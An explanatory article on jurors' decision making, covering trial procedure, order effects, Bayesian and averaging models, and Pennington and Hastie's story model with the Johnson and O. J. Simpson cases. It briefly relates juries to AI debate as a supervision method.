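# Story construction, coherence and order effects in jurors' verdicts

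## What does a juror have to do, and what is an order effect?

A jury is a group of citizens, usually without legal training, who hear the evidence in a court case and decide what the facts are. Bornstein and Greene's *Jury Decision Making* (2011) lists Australia, Canada, England, Japan, Russia, Spain and the United States among the countries that use juries in criminal cases. Jurors hear the evidence a piece at a time, from two sides that want opposite verdicts, and have to turn it into one decision. Psychologists have studied how they do this since the 1950s. Part of that research is about whether hearing the same witnesses and exhibits in a different sequence would change the verdict. An order effect is a difference in judgment that comes only from the sequence of the evidence.

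The same question matters for AI debate, a method of supervising AI in which two AI systems argue for opposed answers and a less capable judge, human or machine, picks one. A jury is the natural comparison because jurors also know less about the matter than the parties do and depend on what two motivated sides choose to show them. But a prosecutor carries a burden of proof that a debater need not carry, and the law fixes the order of speakers in a courtroom, while the designer of an AI debate can have the two systems speak in turn or at the same time.

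### The trial in sequence

After the jurors are chosen and sworn in, an American criminal trial begins with opening statements. The prosecutor describes the evidence to come. The defence lawyer may answer at once, wait until the prosecution has finished its case, or give no opening at all. *Outline of the Trial*, a model text from the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts for explaining the proceedings to jurors, states that an opening statement is not evidence. So at this point a juror may have heard one or two full accounts of the crime but no evidence for either, and has to treat each account as a claim that evidence has yet to support.

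The prosecution then calls its witnesses and offers its documents and objects. The prosecutor questions each witness first, and the defence lawyer cross-examines. Jurors have to follow the testimony, decide how far to believe it, and remember it, sometimes for weeks.

The defence may then present evidence, but it doesn't have to, because the defendant is presumed innocent and the government must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. If the defence calls no witnesses, jurors must still decide whether the prosecution's evidence meets that standard.

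Closing arguments follow, and in federal criminal trials the government speaks both first and last. These arguments are also not evidence. Their chief purpose, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Handbook for Trial Jurors*, is "to present the evidence in logical and comprehensible order". Each lawyer fits the testimony together in the way that most favours the client. The juror, who heard the testimony in no such order, now has to compare two organized accounts of it.

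Jurors usually hear all the evidence before the judge instructs them on the law, including what the prosecution had to prove for each charge. They must then go back over the evidence from memory and apply the law to it. According to Bornstein and Greene, jurors generally understand instructions poorly, and scores under 50% on comprehension tests are not uncommon.

The jurors then withdraw to deliberate in secret. A foreperson presides, and in a federal criminal case all jurors must agree. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia tells jurors to change their minds if the discussion convinces them they were wrong, but not to give up an opinion they still believe is correct.

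The court also asks jurors not even to try to make up their minds until they have heard all the evidence and the law. It explains that people who have come to a preliminary conclusion hesitate to change it, a worry that also underlies much of the research on jurors. This request is harder to follow, because jurors must make sense of each witness's testimony as they hear it without reaching any conclusion.

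### Why the evidence arrives out of order

A jury hears about the events of a crime in a different order from the one in which they happened. One reason is that the prosecution presents its evidence before the defence does, so two witnesses to the same minute may testify weeks apart. The other is the Federal Rules of Evidence (as amended to December 2024). Rule 602 confines an ordinary witness to matters of personal knowledge. Rule 802 bars hearsay, with many exceptions. Hearsay is a statement made outside the trial and offered to prove that what it asserts is true. Because of these rules, no single witness can simply narrate the whole affair. A neighbour who heard a quarrel in March and a car in June tells the jury about both in one sitting, and someone else has to describe what happened in between.

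Rule 611 adds the restriction that cross-examination should keep to the subjects the first questioner raised and to the witness's credibility, so a defence lawyer with a rival account must usually hold most of it back. The rule also gives the judge reasonable control over the order of witnesses and evidence. The stated aims of this control are to make the procedure effective for finding the truth, save time and protect witnesses from harassment, and they do not include presenting events in chronological order.

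Hastie and Pennington (1996), in *The O.J. Simpson Stories*, compare the evidence a jury receives to a historical puzzle with jumbled and missing pieces. The critical event may have had no witnesses. Evidence about motive is always uncertain and sometimes inadmissible. They add that a juror cannot judge some items in isolation, because the meaning of one statement may depend on many others.

Their example is the trial of O. J. Simpson, the former American football star acquitted by a Los Angeles jury in 1995 of murdering Nicole Brown Simpson and Ronald Goldman. In her closing argument, the prosecutor Marcia Clark used a time line to put the evening's events back in order. In her account, Simpson parted from his houseguest at 9:36 p.m., killed the two victims at about 10:15, dropped a bloody glove behind the guest's rooms at 10:53, and walked out of his front door with his luggage at 11:01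 to leave for the airport. The glove looks damning on its own, but the defence claimed that a racist detective, Mark Fuhrman, had planted blood on it. How much the glove proves therefore depends on how far a juror trusts Fuhrman, and taped interviews with him were discovered unexpectedly after the case had begun. A juror who had decided how much the glove proved on first hearing of it would have had to reconsider later.

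### How researchers study jurors

Researchers generally cannot watch real juries deliberate. In 1955 the Chicago Jury Project, the first large programme of research on juries, recorded several deliberations in a federal court. Devine, Clayton and colleagues recount in *Jury Decision Making* (2001) that the resulting protest led the federal government and most states to ban access to the jury room. Some researchers have since interviewed former jurors, searched court records or run experiments in working courts, but most have used mock juries, made up of research participants who read, hear or watch a trial and give a verdict, alone or after deliberating. Devine and colleagues found 206 studies of deliberating juries for the years 1955 to 1999, 136 of which used mock juries.

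Qiao and Lagnado's experiment in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step* (2025) illustrates the method. They recruited 159 people online and gave them a summary of a criminal case, with four pieces of prosecution evidence and four of defence evidence. The case was loosely modelled on that of Sally Clark, an English mother whose conviction for killing her two infant sons was overturned on appeal. The experimenters randomly assigned participants to read either the prosecution's or the defence's evidence first, and to give judgments either after every piece or only after each side's set. Each participant rated the probability of guilt from 0 to 100% and chose a verdict. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything else, including temperament and politics, so the experimenters can attribute a reliable difference between the two orders to the order itself.

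The prosecution goes first in every real criminal trial, so studies of real trials cannot separate the effect of going first from the effect of being the prosecution. Researchers can switch the order of the two sides only in a mock trial.

Jury experiments are less realistic than trials. Qiao and Lagnado's participants spent nine minutes on the task and were paid £1.50. They did not deliberate, and their verdicts did not affect a real defendant. When mock jurors do deliberate, they typically get about 30 minutes, according to Devine and colleagues. In *The Ecological Validity of Jury Simulations*, Bornstein (1999) reviewed the 113 simulations that *Law and Human Behavior* published in its first twenty years and found that 65% used students as jurors, 55% presented the trial in writing, and only two simulations used live actors.

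Bornstein then reviewed how much these shortcuts matter, with reassuring results. Of 26 studies that compared students with other adults, only five found a difference in verdicts, and in only two did the type of juror alter the effect of some other factor in the trial. The medium of presentation changed verdicts in three of eleven studies, and not in a consistent direction. But his review covered who the jurors were and how they received the case, not the effects of deliberation, real consequences or trial length. Trial length is the most serious gap for order effects, because a juror may not remember the first item after three weeks as clearly as a reader does after nine minutes. A long trial could strengthen an effect that depends on forgetting. It could also eliminate an effect that depends on surprise, because lawyers go over the early evidence again in closing.

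The lack of deliberation may matter less than one would expect. Bornstein and Greene report that in roughly 90% of trials the jury reaches the verdict that most jurors favoured when deliberation began, so whatever shapes individual opinions during the trial is likely to shape the outcome.

Most verdicts also can't be checked against a known right answer, although DNA tests or a later confession occasionally settle what happened. Researchers therefore use other standards, such as whether jurors understood the instructions, whether they used the evidence they were supposed to use, and whether a judge would have agreed. In the Chicago project's survey of 3,500 trials, judges agreed with 78% of the juries' verdicts. That figure is of little help in studying order effects, because the judge heard the same evidence in the same order and may have been influenced in the same way. Researchers can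 detect an order effect without knowing the right verdict. They give two groups the same evidence in different orders, and if one group convicts more often, something other than the evidence itself has influenced at least one of them.

### Primacy, recency and the ideal reasoner

An order effect can be a primacy effect, in which earlier material has more influence, or a recency effect, in which later material does. Qiao and Lagnado explain both by how much people revise the view they formed from what they heard first. If people revise it too little, the early material dominates, and if they revise it too much, the late material does.

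"Too little" and "too much" imply a correct amount, which probability theory supplies. Suppose a man is on trial for robbery and a juror, before hearing any evidence, thinks guilt and innocence equally likely, so the odds of guilt are 1 to 1. (A juror who takes the presumption of innocence seriously would start far lower, but the argument is the same from any starting point.) Fibres on the victim's coat match the defendant's jacket. Say the chance of such a match is 80% if he is guilty and 20% if he is innocent. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the item's likelihood ratio, here 4, which measures how strongly it points to guilt. A search of his flat finds none of the stolen goods. The chance of that is 40% if he is guilty and 80% if he is innocent, a ratio of 1/2, so this item points towards innocence.

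Bayes' rule, the theorem that governs how evidence should change a probability, says to multiply the odds by each ratio in turn:

- Fibres first: 1 × 4 = 4, then 4 × 1/2 = 2.
- Search first: 1 × 1/2 = 1/2, then 1/2 × 4 = 2.

Either way, the juror finishes at odds of 2 to 1, a probability of guilt of about 67%. In the first case the probability rises from 50% to 80% before falling to that level, and in the second it drops to 33% before rising to it. The result is the same because multiplication gives the same product in any order.

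Suppose a juror underweights whichever item comes second, so that a ratio of 1/2 counts as 3/4 and a ratio of 4 counts as 2. The final odds are then 3 to 1 if the fibres come first and 1 to 1 if the search comes first. Each order favours the side whose evidence came first, which is called primacy. A juror who overweights the second item produces the opposite pattern, called recency.

The calculation assumes that the two items are independent given guilt or innocence. If we suppose the man guilty, learning of the fibre match does not change what we expect the search to find, and the same holds if we suppose him innocent. Much trial evidence is not independent in this way. Suppose that a friend gives the defendant an alibi, with a ratio of 1/2, and that another witness shows the friend was abroad that night, which makes the alibi worthless. If the alibi comes first, the odds go from 1 to 1/2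 and then back to 1. If the jury already knows that the friend was abroad, the alibi does not change the odds. The weight of each item depends on what came before it, and a juror is right to treat the later witness as an answer to the earlier one. Even so, an ideal reasoner who has heard both witnesses reaches the same odds whichever spoke first.

Verdicts may properly differ when the order of the evidence changes what people say or what their words reveal. Witnesses who have heard earlier testimony can adjust their accounts to fit it, so Rule 615 requires the judge, if a party asks, to keep most witnesses out of the courtroom until their turn. A lawyer who speaks second can reply to the first, and jurors can learn something if that lawyer ignores the other side's best point. They could not learn this from a lawyer who spoke before the point came up. In such cases the two sequences contain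 different information, so a difference in verdicts is not strictly an order effect. Experimenters avoid this problem by writing all the evidence beforehand and rearranging it in blocks, though a defence block written as a reply will read oddly when it comes first.

If the items of evidence were independent, a juror would only need to keep a running total. With evidence like the glove or the alibi, a juror also has to keep track of which items support, explain or undercut which others. Hastie and Pennington propose that jurors do this by building a story.

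## How do jurors turn evidence into a story?

The idea that a trial is a contest between stories goes back to W. Lance Bennett and Martha Feldman's *Reconstructing Reality in the Courtroom* (1981). As *Was He Guilty as Charged?* (Vidmar, Beale and colleagues, 2007) summarises it, the prosecution offers evidence for a story of guilt, the defence tries to show that this story is flawed or incomplete, and the jurors decide which version is correct. The psychologists Hastie and Pennington built on this idea with the story model, a theory of how an individual juror reasons. In this model, jurors construct a causal narrative from the evidence and choose the verdict that best fits that narrative. The model's distinctive claim is that jurors base their verdict on this narrative and not directly on the evidence as they heard it.

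In an older view, which the psychologist Lola Lopes called the meter model, a juror has a single overall strength of belief in guilt that rises or falls with each item of evidence, much like the running odds in the robbery example. Pennington and Hastie, in a chapter of Klein's *Decision Making in Action* (1993), accept that such a model is adequate when the items are few and independent and people know beforehand what scale to judge them on. They expect people to build explanations when the evidence is as jumbled and interdependent as it usually is in a trial.

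### Building the story

The murder trial of Frank Johnson shows how much a juror has to infer. Pennington and Hastie used the case in their early research, including *Representation and Inference in Juror Reasoning* (1980). One afternoon Johnson and Alan Caldwell were drinking in the same bar. A woman asked Johnson for a ride, he agreed, and Caldwell angrily pulled out a straight razor and threatened to kill him. Johnson went home to his wife and six children. At some point that day he put a fishing knife in his pocket. In the evening a friend suggested going back to the bar, and they went in after looking for Caldwell's car. Caldwell arrived about an hour later. He and Johnson walked outside, Caldwell knocked Johnson against a wall, and Johnson's knife killed Caldwell. Johnson testified that Caldwell had threatened him with the razor again and lunged onto the knife. Some witnesses saw no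 razor, and the pathologist found it in Caldwell's back pocket.

The verdict depends largely on why Johnson had the knife and why he went back, and the jurors had little more than his own word for either. According to the story model, jurors fill such gaps with two kinds of background knowledge. One is knowledge of similar events, such as bar fights or the habits of people who carry knives. The other is a set of expectations about what a complete story contains, which Pennington and Hastie call an episode schema. An episode has an initiating event, the mental and physical states that go with it, a goal, actions and consequences, all causally connected. If Johnson wanted revenge, the initiating event is Caldwell's threat, the mental state is humiliation, the goal is to get even, the actions are fetching the knife and returning, and the consequence is Caldwell's death. Witnesses could describe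 the threat, the return and the death, but the jurors had to infer the humiliation and the goal.

Pennington and Hastie (1987), in *Explanation-Based Decision Making*, explain that jurors use these expectations to recognize when an important piece is missing and they need to infer it. Episodes can also contain smaller episodes. Taking the knife is one action in the story of the killing, but it has its own cause and purpose, which a juror may work out in detail or hardly at all.

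The 1980 paper describes how two mock jurors filled gaps in the evidence by inferring whether Johnson wanted revenge. One imagined being in Johnson's place and reasoned that, after being threatened with a razor, he or she would return to the same bar only for revenge. Since Johnson did return, the juror concluded that he wanted revenge. The other noted that Johnson had gone to the park with his family and eaten supper at home, which suggested that he was calm and therefore not seeking revenge. This juror added that a man who had gone home to fetch a weapon would have gone straight back. Neither argument is logically conclusive. Both jurors combined testimony with a belief about how people behave to infer Johnson's motive, which no witness could have observed.

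### Learning the verdicts and finding a match

Jurors learn the possible verdicts from the judge's instructions. In the Johnson case there were four: first-degree murder, second-degree murder, manslaughter, and not guilty because of self-defence. Hastie and Pennington, in *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior*, point out that the definitions are very abstract and that jurors get one chance to learn them. They suppose that a juror remembers each verdict as a list of features (who acted, how, in what mental state and in what circumstances) and a rule for whether the verdict requires all of them or only some.

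Jurors already have ideas of what these crimes are. To many people kidnapping means taking a child from its parents and demanding a ransom, and jurors convict less often when a case meets the legal definition but does not fit that pattern. They also interpret unfamiliar phrases through the events of the case. One self-defence instruction required the defendant to "exhaust all means to avoid combat". Jurors imagined how a man who did this would have acted, and many concluded that he would never have been at the scene of the fight. On that reading the defendant had lost his claim to self-defence simply by being there, which Hastie and Pennington consider a mistake. The story can therefore affect what a juror takes the law to mean, even though the model treats learning the law as a separate stage.

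In the last stage the juror compares the accepted story with each list of features. This can take deliberate thought, as when a juror has to decide whether a man "pinned against a wall" was also "unable to escape", as self-defence requires. Pennington and Hastie argue that the comparison is easier because criminal law defines verdicts by much the same things that an episode contains: a mental state, an action and the circumstances around it. If the story does not satisfy a required feature beyond reasonable doubt, the juror should find the defendant not guilty by default.

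Judges seem to take a shortcut. Hastie and Pennington observed four trial judges deciding two cases that the researchers had also given to mock jurors. The judges built narratives too, but in routine cases they matched them to earlier cases they remembered, such as a typical barroom brawl, instead of checking them against a list.

### Which story a juror accepts, and how confidently

A juror may construct several stories from the same evidence. Hastie and Pennington use the term "certainty principles" for the standards that determine which story the juror accepts and how much he or she trusts it.

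Coverage is how much of the trial evidence a story accounts for. The self-defence story in the Johnson case leaves at least one item unexplained, because if Caldwell was holding the razor when he was stabbed, it is hard to see how it got into his back pocket.

Coherence has three parts. A story is consistent if it contradicts neither itself nor the evidence the juror believes. It is plausible if it agrees with what the juror knows about how things typically happen. It is complete if it has all the parts of an episode, connected by motives and intentions rather than coincidences. For example, a revenge story is incomplete if it includes no reason for Johnson to spend hours at home first.

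A story is unique if it is the only coherent one. If a juror thinks of a second coherent story, they become less confident in the first, even though the first has not changed.

Goodness of fit is how closely the accepted story matches the features of a verdict. The Jury Expert's *Jury Decision Making in Excuse Defense Cases* (2015) lists it as another certainty principle, which applies only when jurors choose among the verdicts.

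Whether a juror accepts a story depends on its coverage and coherence. The juror's confidence in the story depends on both of these and on its uniqueness, and confidence in the verdict also depends on goodness of fit. A juror can therefore accept the prosecution's story as the best available and still acquit, because a rival story or a poor fit with the legal definition leaves a reasonable doubt.

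Hastie and Pennington give no formula for combining the principles, so the model makes no firm prediction when one story covers more of the evidence and another is more plausible. A coherent story can also be false. In their advice to judges, Hastie and Pennington warn that a consistent and plausible story leads jurors to give too little weight to witnesses' credibility and to weak steps in the chain of inference. A story only has to be consistent with the evidence a juror believes, so a juror can make it more consistent by ceasing to believe a witness. Research on coherence shifts has pursued this possibility.

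A rival story lowers confidence only if jurors think of it. Vidmar and colleagues make this point about the film *12 Angry Men*, in which a jury acquits a young man accused of stabbing his father. The jurors discredit the prosecution's witnesses one by one. But the defendant had bought an unusual knife that evening, which he said he lost through a hole in his pocket, and the murder was committed with an identical one. No juror works out a story in which someone else killed the father with such a knife, or tests whether the defendant's account is plausible. Vidmar and colleagues suggest that the jury may have freed a guilty man.

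In many real cases the defence tells no story of the crime and only attacks the prosecution's. According to *The Role of "Stories" in Civil Jury Judgments* (Hastie, 1999), jurors then construct a single story and judge it by how coherent it is and how well it fits the verdict. In Hastie's experiments, adding a weak defence story did not help the defendant. After hearing one, 48% to 54% of mock jurors convicted, compared with 42% to 45% of those who heard none. The difference was not statistically reliable, so the results do not establish that a weak story is worse for the defendant than no story.

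### The interview study

Pennington and Hastie (1986), in *Evidence Evaluation in Complex Decision Making*, investigated whether jurors actually reason this way. They showed people from jury pools a filmed murder trial, asked each person for a verdict, and interviewed them at length about the evidence, the verdict categories and the legal procedure for deciding. The 1980 paper describes an early stage of this research, in which sixty people from a Boston court's jury pool watched a three-hour re-enactment of the Johnson trial and then talked aloud about the case and their decision.

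Pennington and Hastie coded what each juror said as a map with two layers. The first was a chain of events joined by causal links and grouped into episodes, such as the threat in the bar. The second contained the goals and plans that explained why the events happened. An episode counted as central if the juror mentioned it repeatedly, described it in detail and linked it to other episodes. The researchers also classified the inferences behind each episode by form, such as analogy with oneself or argument from contradiction. Some statements were hard to code, including those about what did not happen and what Johnson would have done if he had been smarter.

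The juror who inferred that Johnson wanted revenge chose first-degree murder. This juror's map has a single chain, in which the threat humiliates Johnson, and he fetches the knife and goes back to find Caldwell. The juror who thought Johnson was calm chose self-defence, and that juror's map has two separate chains. In one, Caldwell's threat frightens Johnson. In the other, a friend proposes a drink, and Johnson goes along, though he would rather stay at home and out of trouble, and takes the knife to scare Caldwell off. The first juror's story leaves out the friend's plans. Both maps contain the threat, the time at home, the knife and the return to the bar, but connect them with different causes and goals.

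The 1986 study found the same kind of difference more generally. Jurors represented the evidence as stories and, Hastie adds, did not organize it as a list of arguments for and against. Their stories varied with their verdicts, but their understanding of the verdict categories and their application of the standard of proof did not. This suggests jurors who disagreed about the verdict disagreed mainly about what had happened, and less about what counts as murder or how much doubt is reasonable.

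The jurors added a great deal to the evidence. According to *Psychology in the Jury Room*, the Geophysical Institute's popular account of the research, 45% of the events jurors referred to had not come up in testimony, although the panels collectively recalled 93% of the facts correctly. Upper-middle-class jurors tended to assume that the defendant had gone home to get the knife, which points to premeditation. Working-class jurors were more willing to believe that he routinely carried one.

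The interviews took place after the verdict, so they cannot show whether the stories produced the verdicts. A juror might decide first and then construct a story to justify the decision, or might form a story only when asked for an explanation. Pennington and Hastie acknowledge both problems and address them in later experiments.

Not all jurors go through every stage. In *What's the story?*, Hastie (2008) had twenty students think aloud as they decided whether a company should pay punitive damages in civil cases. Fifteen relied mainly on a narrative, three organized their thinking around the legal elements, and two did neither. Only one considered all the elements that the judge's instructions required. The evidence that jurors build stories is thus stronger than the evidence that they carefully match those stories to the law. Griffin argues in *Narrative, Truth, and Trial* that the story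 model is also incomplete because trials reach their conclusions through a mixture of narrative and other forms of inquiry.

### The Simpson trial

Hastie and Pennington used the certainty principles to interpret the acquittal of O. J. Simpson. The prosecution told one linear story, which joined Clark's time line to a motive based on Simpson's history of violence towards his former wife and a series of incidents that enraged him on the day of the murders. The story also explained the physical evidence. According to the prosecution, Simpson left his blood and dropped a hat and a glove at the scene, dropped the matching glove at home, and had Nicole Brown Simpson's blood on his socks.

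The defence could tell four stories. In Simpson's own account, he was in a good mood, chipped golf balls in his yard, phoned friends and then hurried to catch his flight. In the second, professional killers connected with drug dealing murdered the victims, possibly by mistake. In the third, the police decided too quickly that Simpson was guilty, and Fuhrman, with help from another detective, planted blood to ensure a conviction. In the fourth, poorly trained technicians contaminated the blood samples.

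Hastie and Pennington discuss the stories in prose and do not rate them. Applying their definitions to each story gives roughly this picture:

| Story | Coverage | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Simpson committed the murders | High: his movements, the blood, the gloves, the hat and the socks | A full sequence with a motive, but conflicting police testimony and very little time to clean up |
| Simpson was at home | Low: his mood and movements, but not the blood | Consistent in itself, but with no account of the killings |
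| Professional killers did it | Low: the deaths, but not the evidence against Simpson | Incomplete, with no identified killer and no definite motive |
| The police planted evidence | Fairly high: much of the physical evidence | Has a motive and actions; plausibility varies with a juror's experience of the police |
| Technicians contaminated samples | Moderate: the DNA results, but not the presence of the glove | Needs no motive, but has no account of the killings |

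None of the defence stories was complete on its own, but Hastie and Pennington believe the two about the investigation were effective because either could explain much of the physical evidence without incriminating Simpson. The prosecution's story therefore lost uniqueness. It also lost consistency when the detectives gave different accounts of their first visit to Simpson's house and a nurse gave conflicting reports of drawing his blood. Hastie and Pennington thought it implausible that he could have washed, changed and appeared at his door in about six minutes.

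Evidence can have little influence on a juror who cannot fit it into the story, as the evidence of domestic violence shows. Several jurors did not accept that the earlier violence was a motive for murder. One attributed the violence to drinking, and another said, "This was a murder trial, not domestic abuse." The jurors remembered this evidence but did not connect it to the killings.

Hastie and Pennington also think race affected the verdict by influencing which stories jurors found plausible. African American jurors were more likely to have experienced police misconduct, or to know people who had, and so found it easier to believe that Fuhrman had planted evidence. Hastie and Pennington do not call this an unreasonable bias, since nobody knows how common such misconduct is. Some jurors, however, seem to have acquitted without believing any definite alternative story. A few thought Simpson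 was involved in some way, but found too many gaps in the prosecution's story.

Hastie and Pennington call their discussion speculative and say they arrived at their interpretation after the fact. They had only sketchy information about the jurors, much of it from interviews after the trial. They find it difficult to rule out that prejudice decided some votes, and they think long isolation from home made the jurors eager to finish. The jury reached its verdict after about three hours of discussion. Hastie and Pennington maintain that the model would have predicted the acquittal if they had known enough about the jurors and their experiences during the trial. But the same principles could have explained a conviction, because the prosecution's story covered the most evidence and was the only one with an identified killer, a motive and a full sequence of events.

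## Does the story drive the verdict?

The jurors in the 1986 interview study told their stories after deciding on a verdict, so the stories may only have justified that decision. If jurors use stories that way, a lawyer who tells a better story should not win more votes.

Pennington and Hastie published two experiments on this problem in 1988. In one, they checked whether jurors build stories when no interviewer asks them to explain themselves. In the other, they varied how easily jurors could build a story from the same evidence, to see whether their verdicts would change.

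### A surprise memory test

In the memory experiment, which the psychology blog OnFiction describes, participants read 119 statements from the Johnson trial. Some belonged to the prosecution's story of murder, some to the defence's story of self-defence, some to both and some to neither. The participants chose a verdict and then took an unexpected memory test, which mixed statements they had read with new ones they could have inferred from one of the stories.

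People who chose guilty recognized more of the prosecution-story statements than people who acquitted. They also claimed to remember more sentences that they had never read but that fitted the prosecution's story, while people who acquitted made the same kind of error in favour of the defence. These false memories are more telling, because closer attention to one side would explain recognizing more of its real statements but not remembering sentences that were never there. Jurors who had filled gaps in a story could easily mistake what they had added for testimony. Guessing may account for some of the errors, since a person unsure about a sentence may say yes to whatever suits the verdict. But Hastie adds that an item's place in the story and its links to other evidence also helped to predict how quickly people responded to it and how important they thought it was.

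Pennington and Hastie concluded that jurors build stories spontaneously, but not that the stories cause the verdicts, because the memory test also came after the decision. A juror could decide first and then, unprompted, build a coherent story as a private justification.

### The same evidence in two arrangements

In the other experiment, 130 college students listened to a recorded summary of the Johnson trial. It had 100 sentences of evidence, 50 for each side, and ended with a judge's instruction to choose between murder and not guilty. Pennington and Hastie arranged each side's sentences either in story order, the sequence in which the events had happened, or in witness order, the sequence in which the witnesses had described them at the original trial.

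The statements from the memory experiment show how much the order of the evidence can differ from the order of the story. They open with a police sergeant on foot patrol at 9 p.m., who hears loud voices from the direction of the bar and finds Johnson and Caldwell outside. A juror who hears the evidence in this order learns of the men's last confrontation before learning that Caldwell had threatened Johnson with a razor that afternoon. In story order, the threat comes first, so the juror already has a possible motive in mind when the men walk outside.

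The percentage of students who chose guilty in each of the four groups was:

| | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| **Prosecution in story order** | 59% | 78% |
| **Prosecution in witness order** | 31% | 63% |

Story order helped whichever side used it. The prosecution's use of it raised the conviction rate by 15 or 28 percentage points, and the defence's use lowered it by 19 or 32 points, depending on how the other side arranged its evidence. When both sides used the same arrangement, the advantages roughly cancelled out. With about 32 students in each group, any single conviction rate could be off by as much as 17 points, so the exact size of these effects is uncertain. But the rate was 31% when only the defence used story order and 78% when only the prosecution did, a gap much too large to be chance.

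This result is hard to explain if jurors choose a verdict from the evidence and add the story later. All the students heard the same hundred sentences, so any difference in their verdicts had to come from the order of the sentences.

The students also rated a side's case as stronger when it came in story order. Their rating of each case depended partly on how the other side's evidence was arranged, which Pennington and Hastie take as support for the principle of uniqueness. But students who heard both sides in story order were more confident in their verdict, whichever it was, than those who heard only one side or neither that way. Pennington and Hastie had not predicted this, and uniqueness would suggest the opposite, since two easily built stories should leave a juror less sure than one. Perhaps jurors who understand the rejected story clearly can also see what is wrong with it, but the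 experiment did not test this.

Story order is about how evidence is arranged within one side's case, not which side goes first. The prosecution's evidence came before the defence's in all four groups, as it does in court, so the experiment cannot show whether a side gains from speaking first or last. Presenting a side's sentences in the order of events helped that side, which is an order effect but not a primacy or recency effect.

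Lawyers cannot present testimony entirely in story order, but they can tell jurors the story beforehand in an opening statement. Hastie reports an unpublished experiment in which 75% of mock jurors convicted after an opening statement that introduced the prosecution's story, compared with 40% after one that introduced the defence's. His test statistic implies that each group had only about 20 people. An opening statement also tells jurors which verdict the lawyer wants, so an early leaning towards that verdict could explain the difference just as well as the story could.

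### Could forgetting explain the result?

Evidence in a jumbled order may be harder to remember. If students forgot more of the prosecution's evidence when it came witness by witness, they would have had fewer reasons to convict. A juror who added up the remembered items without forming a story would also convict less often, so the result would not be evidence that stories drive verdicts.

Pennington and Hastie addressed this possibility in a 1992 paper. Their Experiment 1 again varied how easily mock jurors could construct a story, and verdicts again changed. Memory for the evidence was equivalent in all conditions, so it could not explain the different verdicts. Pennington and Hastie infer that the verdicts differed because of how the jurors had connected the facts. The ease of constructing a story also changed how strongly evidence about credibility influenced the verdict. If jurors judged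 each witness separately, information that a witness was unreliable should count equally however the rest of the evidence was arranged.

This argument works by elimination, but it leaves at least one other explanation open. Evidence in chronological order is easier to follow, and people may find an easily followed case more convincing without building a causal story from it. Equal memory does not rule this out. The false memories in the earlier experiment make it less likely, because they suggest that people had added connecting events of their own.

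### What the rival theories predict

In the theory of weighted averaging, a juror gives each item of evidence a value, for how strongly it points to guilt, and a weight, for how important or believable it is. The final judgment is the average of the values, with the heavier items counting for more:

judgment = (w₀s₀ + w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₀ + w₁ + … + wₙ)

Here s is an item's value and w is its weight, and s₀ and w₀ are the value and weight of the juror's initial opinion. Suppose a juror in the robbery case starts at 5 on a ten-point scale of guilt, with a weight of 1. The fibres have a value of 8 and a weight of 2, and the fruitless search has a value of 2 and a weight of 1. The judgment is (5 + 16 + 2) / 4, or 5.75, whichever item comes first.

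The order of the evidence makes no difference in Bayesian updating either, so both theories, in their simplest form, predict the same conviction rate in all four of Pennington and Hastie's groups. The rates actually differed, in the way the story model predicted.

Rearranging one side's evidence moves some sentences earlier and others later. An averaging theory in which an item's weight depends on when the juror hears it would therefore fit the results only if story order happened to move the more persuasive sentences into the more heavily weighted positions for both sides. Averaging would also fit the results if an item instead gained weight when the juror understood how it connects with the others, but that comes close to adopting the story model as an explanation of the weights.

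The effect of a weak defence is another difficulty for both rivals. Evidence that points even slightly towards innocence should lower a Bayesian's odds of guilt, and it should lower an average that is higher than the value of that evidence. In Hastie's experiments, a weak defence story seemed to raise convictions slightly, though not reliably. Hastie credits McKenzie, Lee and Chen (2002) with finding that mock jurors convicted more often after a weak defence story than after none. In the story model, a poor alternative can make the prosecution's account look better by comparison. A Bayesian could reply that a weak defence is itself evidence of guilt, because an innocent defendant would probably have had a better one.

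The rivals also differ over what it means to weigh a single item of evidence. Griffin discusses the 2008 trial of Mark Jensen, a Wisconsin man accused of poisoning his wife, Julie. Shortly before her death, she had given a neighbour a sealed letter for the police that named her husband as the first suspect if anything happened to her. The prosecution presented it as the letter of a frightened woman. The defence said she was suicidal and wanted to frame her unfaithful husband. The letter has no obvious value on its own that could be included in an average. Griffin draws on the legal scholars Michael Pardo and Ronald Allen, who argue that jurors compare how well each account, if true, would explain all the evidence together. On this view, the jury had to decide whether murder or suicide better explained the letter and the other evidence. It convicted Jensen, and one juror called the letter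 a "clear road map".

Bayes' rule can represent this comparison as the letter's likelihood ratio. It specifies how to use the two probabilities in that ratio, but not how to estimate them. A juror can hardly estimate how probable such a letter was if Jensen was guilty, or if he was innocent, without first imagining why Julie Jensen would have written it.

Hastie still considers mathematical models useful as more abstract descriptions of the overall judgment, and notes that averaging has described jurors' decisions better than Bayesian updating has. In two further experiments in the 1992 paper, the story model did better when people gave one judgment at the end, while a simple adjustment model did better when they judged each block of evidence in turn.

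### Jurors who argue and cases without a plot

Some people justify a verdict by arguing from the evidence rather than telling a story. *Evidence coverage and argument skills* (2004) describes a study in which people on jury duty explained their verdicts in two abridged trials. The researchers distinguished these two kinds of justification and measured each person's skill in argument and how much of the testimony they used. People who used a relatively large share of the testimony in one trial tended to do so in the other, which suggests that thoroughness is partly a trait of the juror. Skill in argument and the amount of evidence used both helped to predict the verdict. The story model does not include argumentative skill, so it leaves out at least one difference between jurors who hear the same case.

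The jurors who were most certain did not use the most evidence. This is compatible with the model, even though the model holds that coverage makes jurors more confident. Confidence also depends on coherence and uniqueness, and jurors can improve both by ignoring testimony that doesn't fit their story. The study also counted the testimony that people used in a justification, which may be less than their story could account for.

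Hastie's twenty students, who were told to think aloud as they decided civil cases, provide some evidence that narrative is the more common habit. The research assistants who classified their reasoning had a category for weighing arguments for and against, but put none of the students in it. Thinking aloud left less time for a justification to replace the original reasoning than an interview afterwards would have, although someone who has read the whole case may already lean towards a verdict.

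Hastie also uses these civil cases to answer the objection that the model suits only crimes, with their motives and violent endings. In one, an employee had been abducted from a poorly guarded shopping mall, and in another, a boat maker's inadequate recall had led to four deaths. The case materials contained no summary story, but most of the students constructed one, often with corporate greed as the motive that connected the events. Twelve of the twenty considered whether the company's conduct had caused the harm, and seven of those did so by imagining a different course of events. They asked, for example, whether the assault would still have happened if the mall had employed more guards. The judge's instructions had not mentioned this test. It is a form of argument, but it requires a story, because the juror has to change one event and imagine what would follow.

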